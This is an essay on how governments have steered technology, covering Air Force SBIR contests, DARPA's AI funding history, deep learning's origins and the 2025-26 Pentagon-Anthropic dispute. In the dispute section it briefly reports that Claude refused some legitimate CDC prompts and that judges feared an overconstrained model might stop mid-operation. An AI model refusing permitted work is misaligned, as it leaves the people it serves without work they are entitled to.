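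One main reason for caution is that the agency may have picked fields that were ready to take off, and a field can be ready before its patents show it. Gross and Sampat reply that OSRD chose projects to help win the war and gave little thought to later civilian demand. The other is that the comparison with Britain and France also reflects later purchases, since the American military went on to buy far more electronics than theirs did. Any effect of those purchases would still be government influence on direction, but it would not be due to the wartime contracts.

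Of these studies, only Gross and Sampat's shows public research money changing both what people invented and where they invented it. Even OSRD, whose spending they studied, was not trying to build a civilian electronics industry around Boston. Moretti and colleagues found more research in the industries that got the money, and Fieldhouse and Mertens found more productive firms, but neither result shows whether people invented different things. Kantor and Whalley's finding about location concerns where factories grew, not where people invented.

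### Open and specified contests at the Air Force

Specifications helped in some of the histories but not in others. For example, the Air Force backed the wrong design with molecular electronics, but its need for lighter missile guidance helped the integrated circuit. A change in how the Air Force runs its research contests lets researchers study the effect of specifications across thousands of companies instead of a few famous ones.

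The contests belong to the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, which Congress created in 1982 and which pays small companies for early work on new products. (Wallsten's finding that public money had replaced private money came from the same program.) In its Conventional contests, the Air Force describes the product it wants, often very narrowly. One asked for a durable, conductive replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 the Air Force added Open contests, in which a company can propose any technology that it thinks the service might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, compared the two. (Rathje worked for the Air Force.)

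Both kinds of contest use the same review process. Evaluators separately score each proposal on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects. The Air Force adds up the scores, ranks the proposals, and funds them from the top until the money runs out. The budget determines the cutoff, and a company just above it is probably much like one just below it. If the winners near the cutoff later do better than the losers near it, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

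Howell and colleagues applied it to 2,283 companies that entered between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. The table gives the effect of winning on the chance of each outcome by January 2023, in percentage points.

| Outcome after the contest | Average for all applicants | Effect of a Conventional award | Effect of an Open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Pentagon contract outside the program | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
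| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| A patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| A patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| More than one further award from the program | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

An Open award made a company much more likely to sell to the military, raise private money and patent an invention, even though it paid only about $50,000, a third as much as a Conventional award. Conventional awards had no clear benefit, but they made winners more likely to win another award. The Pentagon does not want these repeat wins, because some companies live on such awards for years without selling a product to anyone.

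The Conventional estimates in the table are imprecise. The one for Pentagon contracts is compatible with anything from a loss of about 24 points to a gain of about 7. But Howell and colleagues also analyzed a larger sample of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003. In that sample, the estimated effect of a Conventional award on later contracts was a loss of 2 points, and the data are compatible with a gain of at most half a point. The estimated effect of an Open award was a gain of about 7 points.

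The originality score is the nearest the study comes to measuring direction. It depends on how widely a patent's citations to earlier patents are spread across fields:

originality = 1 − Σⱼ cⱼ²

where cⱼ is the share of the citations that go to field j. A patent that cites only one field scores 0. One that divides its citations equally among four fields scores 1 − 4 × 0.25², or 0.75. Open winners were more likely to get patents that combined ideas from many fields, but the score doesn't show which fields those were, or whether the Air Force cared about them.

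### Did openness help, or did better companies apply?

In Open contests, 9.7 percent of applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2.3 percent in Conventional contests, and more of them came from places like Silicon Valley. Perhaps an award helps such companies more, whatever the rules of the contest.

When Howell and colleagues adjusted for each company's age, size and type of technology, their results changed little. Among 507 companies that had entered a Conventional contest before they tried an Open one, an Open award raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract by about 15 percentage points, so the benefit did not depend on attracting newcomers.

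Their other test compared Conventional contests with one another, counting a contest as less specific if the proposals it received varied more. Winning raised the chance of a later patent by about 7 percentage points more in the less specific contests than in the more specific ones, or about 6 after adjusting for the type of company. The difference in the effect on Pentagon contracts was smaller and could be due to chance. In earlier work, Howell found that similar awards from the Department of Energy were effective. That department describes its topics much more broadly, such as advances in geothermal energy.

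The explanation in the paper is that companies know about technologies the Air Force hasn't heard of, or hasn't realized it could use. An Open award gives a company a reason to find a military customer for something it is already developing for civilians, and the prospect of a large contract then helps it raise money. The results support this, since the effect on Pentagon contracts was larger among companies outside the aerospace and defense industry. The best-known winner is Anduril, a military technology start-up that received an Open award in 2019 and at least $756 million in military contracts through 2023. (It had investors before it applied, and might have done as well without the award.)

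The reform impressed Congress, which by 2022 required every part of the Pentagon with an SBIR program to hold at least one Open contest a year. But the evidence is weaker than the number of companies suggests. The main sample has 328 Conventional contests but only six Open ones, all from 2018 and 2019, so anything unusual about those two years could have affected the results. Three or four years is also too short to tell whether a technology matters, although it is long enough for a company to win a contract.

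The study also covers only one kind of specification, the Conventional topic, in which the government tells a company which product to develop. For Minuteman II and the ARPANET, the government instead described what each system had to do and left the method to contractors. Howell and colleagues have good evidence against telling small companies exactly what to make, but they did not test whether a demanding performance target backed by a large order would do better or worse than an open invitation.

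### Whether the government got what it wanted

None of these studies measures whether a government got the technology it wanted. They count patents, private research, output and contracts because companies and agencies record these consistently across thousands of cases. An agency's purpose is much harder to record because it may be secret or change partway through a project, and officials may disagree about it, as the military services did over GPS.

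NASA set out to land people on the moon and did so, but an estimate of manufacturing growth does not include that achievement, as Whalley acknowledges in the interview. Apollo would be a clear success as a test of whether a government can get a particular capability by paying for it, even if its effect on the productivity of other industries might be disappointing.

Howell and colleagues come closer, because they treat a later Pentagon contract as a sign that the military adopted a company's technology. But they track companies rather than products, so an award to develop a sensor counts as a success if the company later sold the Navy some software. The measure can also miss successes. A company that solved the silver paint problem and sold its coating to Lockheed Martin for use on Air Force aircraft would probably not appear in the contract records.

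A study of steering would have to start with what agencies asked for. Researchers could take every requirement that a military service issued over some period, including those for canceled projects, and find out whether anyone met it, how late they were, and whether a similar product would have appeared anyway. The results might differ greatly from a count of patents or designs. The Pentagon's VHSIC program, for instance, would do well in a count of working chip designs, but it was slow to achieve the Pentagon's goal of getting those chips into weapons.

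## Government funding of AI research before the current boom

DARPA, the agency behind the ARPANET, was the main funder of American AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s. At first it mostly let researchers decide how to spend the money. In 1983 it began a program to build intelligent machines for the military, and the program eventually cost a billion dollars. It largely passed over deep learning, the method that today's AI systems mainly rely on.

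The field began with private money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field, and researchers from Bell Labs and IBM helped organize it. IBM then lost interest, and an internal report of about 1960 argued against broad support. The military was already paying for some of the early work. The Air Force funded the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems, and the Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network. (A neural network learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between artificial neurons.)

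After DARPA opened a computing office in 1962, it concentrated its AI funding at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and asked for little in return. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but later stopped funding, quotes an interview with Allen Newell, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist. Newell recalled that he told the agency about his plans only in general terms, and that once the money came, "we did what we thought was right with it."

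DARPA chose which researchers to fund and let them choose the direction, but choosing researchers can also favor some ideas over others. Most of the researchers at the three universities wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules, and one of the best known, Marvin Minsky of MIT, became a critic of neural networks. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book on what a network with a single layer of connections could not do. A neuron in such a network switches on if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, where x₁ and x₂ are its inputs (each 0 or 1), w₁ and w₂ are the connection strengths, and t is a threshold. It can't be made to switch on only when exactly one input is 1. To do that, w₁ and w₂ would each have to be greater than t, and t couldn't be negative, or the neuron would switch on when both inputs are 0. But then w₁ + w₂ would also be greater than t, so the neuron would wrongly switch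 on when both inputs are 1.

Adding a second layer solves the problem, but nobody at the time had a good way to train one. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020), an article written with the agency's support, partly attributes a roughly 15-year decline in neural network funding to the book. DARPA's preference for a few laboratories probably made it harder for researchers using this unfashionable approach to find money elsewhere. It is unclear how much the lost funding set the field back, because the computers of the 1970s were far too slow to train the networks that later succeeded.

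### The cuts of the 1970s

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. Congress soon repealed it, but the Pentagon kept most of the policies it had adopted to comply. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, wanted every project to have milestones and a definition of success. He disagreed with AI researchers who told him that his job was to give money to good people without asking questions.

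Roland and Shiman report that basic research fell from about 60 percent of the computing office's budget to about 40 percent, while the total budget stagnated. The National Research Council found that funding for the three main universities hardly fell in the first years of the new policy. So at first, the policy changed what researchers at the leading American laboratories had to work on more than it changed how much money they had.

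Speech recognition was an exception. In 1971 DARPA had committed $3 million a year for five years to a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, while getting the meaning wrong less than 10 percent of the time. It left the method open. Most of the teams tried to give their programs knowledge of grammar and of the subject under discussion. James Baker, a student at Carnegie Mellon, relied on statistics instead. His program looked for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

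P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce the recorded sound, and the second is the probability that people would say those words in that order. "Ice cream" and "I scream" sound nearly the same, but "ice cream" is far more likely after "a bowl of".

Harpy, a successor to Baker's program, met the target in 1976, though only with five speakers and a narrow range of sentences. DARPA's managers and the researchers had never agreed on how to test the systems, and some of the managers considered the research program a failure. The agency dropped its plan for another five years of work before it could see that the first five had produced a lasting method. Baker had already moved to IBM, one of the few places still working on the problem, and in 1982 he and his wife Janet founded Dragon Systems, which later sold dictation software. DARPA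 returned to speech in 1984, this time testing every team each year on the same material.

The cuts went deeper in Britain. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no background in AI, to review the field, and he reported in 1973 that programs that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. One reason was the number of possibilities a program had to consider. If it has ten choices at each of ten steps, there are ten billion possible sequences. The council reduced its support, and AI research shrank to a handful of universities. British researchers had few other sources of money, so one skeptical report could do more damage there than Heilmeier did in the United States.

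### The Strategic Computing program

By the early 1980s DARPA wanted to direct AI research as well as fund it. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed spending about $600 million over five years on machines that could see, understand speech and reason. The plan included three military applications meant to "pull" the research forward by creating demand for it: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles around an aircraft carrier.

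Robert Kahn, who co-designed TCP/IP and ran the agency's computing office, wanted to build up a broad base of technology and see what it made possible. Its director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would pay for anything so vague and insisted on applications with deadlines. The published plan included both approaches.

The plan relied mainly on expert systems for reasoning. These systems apply rules that programmers have collected from human specialists, such as "if fuel pressure drops and the pump is running, suspect a stuck valve". New parallel computers, in which many processors work at the same time, would supply the speed. Roland and Shiman write that the program discounted neural networks.

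Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the self-driving vehicle near Denver. In the summer of 1987 it became the first vehicle to cross open country on a route it chose itself. That November it averaged 14 kilometers an hour on a test road and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 kilometers an hour. But the company had to give public demonstrations on fixed dates, so its engineers tended to use existing methods instead of risking newer ones from the university laboratories. Roland and Shiman judged that the project had stifled the technology it was meant to advance. The Army showed little interest in the vehicle, and DARPA canceled it in April 1988.

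The pilot's assistant combined five expert systems for mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the situation outside, tactics, and communication with the pilot. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a test of Lockheed's version in March 1988. In a simulated flight, it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot how to evade an attack. The computers took three hours to process the 30-minute flight, so the system was six times too slow for a real cockpit. Faster computers were coming, but the project ended in the early 1990s without producing a system that pilots could use in combat.

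The Navy's project did best. Officers at the Pacific Fleet used the test version as if it were a finished product and worked with DARPA to improve it. The Navy got two useful expert systems for planning and analysis. Speech recognition also met or exceeded its goals. A program for planning military transport, added later, was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that some people credited it with repaying everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI.

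None of this work produced the general machine intelligence described in the plan. Each expert system worked only in the narrow area for which its programmers had written rules, and nobody found a way to build one that could be adapted to any task. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which would not get easier with more rowers. He cut funding for AI and favored parallel computers. The program ended in 1993 after spending just over $1 billion. By then, its managers were mainly pursuing a computer that could do a trillion calculations a second.

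Both Minuteman II and the self-driving vehicle began with a demanding military requirement. When the Air Force wanted lighter missile guidance, working integrated circuits already existed, but the vehicle needed a way for a computer to interpret camera images, which nobody had yet invented. Roland and Shiman draw a similar contrast with the Apollo spacecraft, whose managers could plan how to connect the parts because the parts existed or were within reach.

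Strategic Computing unintentionally helped neural networks a little. Around 1990 Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon, trained one to steer a van using camera images paired with a human driver's steering. The program had paid for the university's work on self-driving vehicles and for the parallel computer Pomerleau used for training. DARPA had also started a separate neural network program in 1988, which ran for eight years.

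### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's trade ministry announced its own plan for intelligent computers in October 1981, and fear of it helped DARPA get money from Congress. The plan became the Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, lasted about ten years and cost roughly $400 million. The ministry committed more firmly than DARPA did to one technical approach, in which computers would reason by applying formal logic to stored facts and engineers would build special parallel machines to run these logic programs.

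The engineers built the machines, but few people outside the project wanted to write programs for them. Ordinary computers also got faster every year, so companies had little reason to buy a special one. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

According to Roland and Shiman, Japan's Fifth Generation project helped the country build up its computer industry, but the American lead in AI and software grew during the same decade. They are cautious about crediting DARPA's Strategic Computing program with that growth, because even some of the program's supporters thought Japan had chosen the wrong route before the United States responded. Both governments had funded programs that reasoned with explicit rules. DARPA lost less from this mistake because it also funded several kinds of computer, statistical work on speech and, from 1988, neural networks.

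### The driverless-vehicle contests

In March 2004, DARPA held a desert race for self-driving vehicles, with a $1 million prize for the fastest to finish the 142-mile course within a time limit. Fifteen vehicles started, and none got past eight miles (Kash, 2007, *R&D, DARPA style*). The agency doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005 on a 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

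Stanley, Stanford's car, showed why it helped to let teams choose their own methods. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had concluded after years of work that no single vision program could handle every kind of road. Stanford's team had Stanley keep learning as it drove. Its lasers found smooth ground just ahead, and its computer used the camera's view of that ground to learn what a drivable surface looked like at that moment. The computer could then recognize the same surface beyond the lasers' range, which let the car drive faster.

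The prize was a small fraction of the $13 million that DARPA had spent on the first phase of Martin Marietta's vehicle, but comparing the two amounts makes the contest look more cost-effective than it was. The teams in 2005 had GPS, better lasers and far faster computers, and many of their members had learned robotics in laboratories that DARPA had supported for twenty years.

The contests advanced self-driving technology more than they advanced the military use the government had in mind. Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, and the military fell far short of it. Google hired Stanley's team leader, Sebastian Thrun, along with other contestants, and in 2009 started the project that became the robotaxi company Waymo.

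### Where deep learning came from

Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. To train one, a computer compares the network's answer with the correct answer and calculates an error, E. It then works backward through the layers to find how much E would change if each connection strength w changed slightly, and replaces w with

w − η × ∂E/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After enough examples, the errors shrink. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made this method widely known in 1986, with money from the Office of Naval Research and a private foundation.

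Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the military's role in American AI. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, helped bring him there, and in 2004 it started a small program on neural networks led by Hinton. The program paid mainly for researchers to meet and exchange ideas, at a time when most of their colleagues preferred other methods. Companies also supported some neural network research. At AT&T's Bell Labs, Yann LeCun developed networks that read handwritten numbers, and banks used them to process checks.

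The breakthrough came in 2012 at a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Programs trained on 1.2 million examples and then had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. A network built by Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, was wrong 15.3 percent of the time, and the runner-up 26.2 percent. Krizhevsky trained the winning network in about six days on two video-game graphics cards that cost around $500 each.

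Alspector and Dietterich attribute the success of deep learning to better algorithms, much larger data sets and graphics chips. These had quite different origins. University researchers with public grants did most of the work on the algorithms. Fei-Fei Li's team, at Princeton and then Stanford, built a data set from photographs that people had posted on the web for their own reasons. The team paid thousands of people, hired through an Amazon marketplace for online work, to label them. The National Science Foundation and technology companies supported the project.

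The chips came from the games industry. To draw a scene, a graphics chip does the same arithmetic on many pixels at once, and a neural network needs much the same kind of calculation. DARPA had been right in the 1980s that AI would need parallel computers. It supported the Connection Machine CM-2 and bought it for researchers. The CM-2 had 65,536 simple processors and could sustain 2 to 10 billion calculations a second on large problems, while each of Krizhevsky's cards had a peak speed of about 1.5 trillion. Gamers had paid for that improvement, but DARPA helped fund a project at Stanford to make graphics chips easier to use for other calculations. The project's leader, Ian Buck, went on to develop CUDA, the chipmaker Nvidia's software for that purpose, which Krizhevsky used.

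The agency had also started a program on deep learning in 2009, and Alspector and Dietterich write that this investment produced results after the 2012 contest. The timing fits their account, but the winning team worked in Toronto, and other groups were close behind. A publicly funded laboratory in Switzerland had already won several image recognition contests with similar networks run on graphics chips. If Hinton's team had not entered in 2012, someone else would probably have shown the same thing within a year or two.

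Company laboratories then took over much of the field. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It relied heavily on attention, a method of weighting earlier words by how much they matter for the next one. Researchers in Montreal with Canadian public grants had shown in 2014 how useful attention was for translation. OpenAI used transformers for the models that led to ChatGPT in 2022, and trained them largely on text from the web.

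Governments funded many of the people and ideas behind deep learning, but none picked it as the way to build AI. When the American and Japanese governments set out to build intelligent machines in the 1980s, they spent most of the money on other methods. The agencies that helped deep learning most gave researchers modest grants and let them choose their own problems. Those grants may still have affected the direction of AI research by keeping an unpopular method alive until computers were fast enough to make it work, at which point companies took it up.

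### Ruttan's forecast

Ruttan wrote in 2006 that private firms were unlikely to become an important source of new general-purpose technologies over the next several decades without substantial public support for research. He cited the usual problem that a firm can't charge for most of the gains it creates for others, and argued that few companies can wait ten or twenty years for a return. He expected the most important new technologies to come from molecular biology.

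Ruttan's prediction about who would pay has held up poorly. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013 and the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, well before either had a major product to sell, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Highnam (2018), in *DARPA AI Strategy*, put DARPA's entire proposed budget at $3.4 billion. Google's parent company spent about $21 billion on research and development that year. Ruttan underestimated how patient a company could be when it had a very profitable search advertising or software business that AI could improve.

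His condition about public support makes the forecast harder to judge. More than fifty years passed between the perceptron and the 2012 contest, and for much of that time American universities depended on the government. Federal agencies provided the vast majority of their money for computing research, according to the National Research Council. If support from decades earlier counts, he was right, because today's models were built with private money but relied on research that the public had largely paid for. By that standard, though, hardly any modern technology could prove him wrong. He was arguing for more public money after 2006, and governments gave deep learning fairly little before companies started spending heavily on it.

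Ruttan's argument is stronger for the earlier decades, when neural networks had little commercial value. IBM's early interest in AI lasted only a few years. AT&T broke up its neural network team when the company split in 1996, just as the team's check reader was coming into wide use.

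## What governments have been able to get from AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Companies now pay for most AI development, so a government that wants to influence it has to buy their products, attach conditions to its purchases, restrict their exports or ask for voluntary commitments. The United States has tried all of these since the start of 2025. It has gotten quick access to some of the best models and, from most companies, wide freedom in how to use them. It is harder to find a case of a company building something different because the government wanted it.

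### How much the government buys

In 1962 the US government bought the whole output of the integrated circuit industry. The government's share of AI spending is now probably below one percent. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counted federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts and could eventually spend up to $91.8 billion on them. The Defense Department accounted for nearly 99 percent of the $91.8 billion.

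One forecast puts the world's spending on AI in 2026 at about $2.5 trillion. The federal $7.2 billion is 0.3 percent of that, but it covers two and a half years, so an average year comes to about $2.9 billion, or 0.1 percent. The world figure also includes data centers and other infrastructure, which *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026), by the same researchers, puts at 54 percent of the total. Software makes up only 18 percent, or about $450 billion, and the federal average is about 0.6 percent of that. The federal count, however, misses any contract that pays for AI without mentioning it in the description. Even if agencies spent the full $91.8 billion in a single year, it would be less than 4 percent of the world total.

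Federal AI spending is growing quickly, though not quite as quickly as the published numbers suggest. Denford and colleagues report that the amount committed rose by 966 percent from their previous count. That is consistent with the earlier total of $675 million in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza. Their article on federal AI policy gives the earlier total as $355 million, which would make the rise more than 1,900 percent. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because $355 million was the potential value of contracts in their 2022 count. The latest count covers about 30 months and the previous one about 20, so the amount committed per month rose about sevenfold.

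Much of the contract value goes to firms such as Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, which build systems for agencies but do not train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that train those models depend very little on the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI got agreements of the same size that summer. By February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so even the full amount, $100 million a year, would have been less than 1 percent of its sales.

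### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic let military users do several things it did not allow ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

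In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform that gives its staff AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use".

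The Pentagon denied intending to use AI in either of the ways Anthropic objected to, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). If the denial was accurate, the dispute was more about who would make the final decision than about any planned operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

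Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and signed the formal designation on March 3.

The Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another supplier. Losing those sales would hardly have hurt Anthropic. The order to contractors was far more serious, because the military's contractors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run data centers that Anthropic needs. Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department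 of War.) So most of the government's leverage came from its power over Anthropic's other customers and suppliers, and very little came from its own purchases.

Hegseth had used two different laws, which led to cases in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that his use of the first law was illegal and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Lin also cited an email from March 4, the day after the designation, in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but she blocked the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

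On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable, citing the danger that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation.

This is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. But a model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. The judges' concern therefore has some basis, but it applies to every company's models. At a hearing in May, Neomi Rao,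 one of the two judges in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain but can't stop contractors from using it for unrelated work. Both rulings may still change. The government was expected to appeal the first. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (summarized in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive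 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Anthropic kept its two restrictions throughout the dispute. It still went public in November, in what the Associated Press reported was the largest initial public offering on record, though nobody knows how much business it lost before then.

### Replacing Claude

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to the Associated Press report *Judge* (Huamani 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the same day that he shared Anthropic's two "red lines". Amodei told his employees that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon's deals with other companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Competition among the companies therefore gave the Pentagon much of what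 it had failed to get by threatening Anthropic.

Removing Claude took longer. The military used it in the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence and helps officers pick targets. Palantir owns the platform, although public money paid for its development. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that just starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Engineers had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified data.

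Switching models is also difficult because each one fails in its own way, according to Scientific American. Someone who has used Claude for months has learned when not to trust it, and has to learn this again with a new model. The military's old second-sourcing rule avoided this problem for chips because the second supplier had to make an identical part. No AI company makes an identical copy of a competitor's model, so having several suppliers protects the Pentagon from losing access to AI, but its staff still have to relearn when not to trust a model each time they switch.

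Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, after missing its original target of the end of August (summarized in Korean in 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Toh and Mullins were still not convinced three weeks later, but the reports they cite on the military's struggle to remove Claude date from March. The president had told agencies to drop Anthropic at once, but replacing it seems to have taken about seven months.

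Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he had an incentive to say so. But an anonymous official told Vincent about paying for Claude at home and doing in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The difference came mainly from restrictions on GenAI.mil rather than the choice of model. The official could not build agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, or use AI inside an email inbox. The Pentagon accounts for nearly all the potential value of federal AI contracts, yet it was giving at least some of its staff a worse product than anyone could buy with a monthly subscription.

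### Capabilities or terms of use

The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what military users asked Claude to do. If Amodei had signed on February 27, the Pentagon would have had the same model the next day, with fewer limits on its use.

The military has had some effect on how models behave. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security customers, and other companies have supplied versions of their models adapted for government use. The changes mostly affect what a model will agree to do and how it handles military material. The model's underlying abilities come from training that the company has already done for everyone else. Such versions are closer to the KC-135, which Boeing adapted from an aircraft it had already decided to build, than to the Minuteman II guidance system.

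Amodei did raise a question about capability when he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A buyer like the Air Force of 1962 might have responded by specifying how reliable the model had to be and offering a large order to whoever achieved it. But in the court's account, the negotiations were about contract wording. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models that companies already had.

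Something close to the reverse of steering happened with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and first offered to others for defensive cybersecurity. A private company developed a capability that mattered for national security, and the government had to adjust its policy. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company. On April 17, seven weeks after the president had told agencies never to use Anthropic's products again, Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted news reports from about that time that the National Security Agency and NASA were already using it. The government still had not fully adjusted its policy by September, when a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick,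 the commerce secretary. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that is not entirely aligned on the company.

### The neutrality rule

The government has used purchasing rules more directly to influence what models say. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued detailed instructions and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies.

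Unlike the "any lawful use" demand, the neutrality requirement is a specification for the product itself, but a loose one. A developer can meet much of it by disclosing documents, such as the standing instructions it gives the model and the results of its own tests. Little contract money depends on the rule. Officials can exempt national security systems, and agencies other than the Defense Department account for only about $1.1 billion of the $91.8 billion in potential contracts.

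OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political bias in the fall of 2025. The order may have encouraged them, but they also had commercial reasons, because they sell to people of all political views. Meta had announced in April 2025, three months before the order, that it was trying to remove a left-leaning bias from its Llama models. Several companies were therefore already working on what the rule required, and it is hard to tell whether any of them trained a model differently because of it.

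### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. On December 3, the White House announced the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

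It is too early for the accord to have had much effect. The auditors will start work before the standards exist, so at first each may have to decide with its client what to check. Some of the companies have also had outside testing before. OpenAI and Anthropic let an independent group test GPT-4 and an early version of Claude for dangerous abilities before releasing them in 2023. An auditor could make a real difference at companies that have done less of this. But these first commitments cover how a company manages its risks, not which capabilities it develops.

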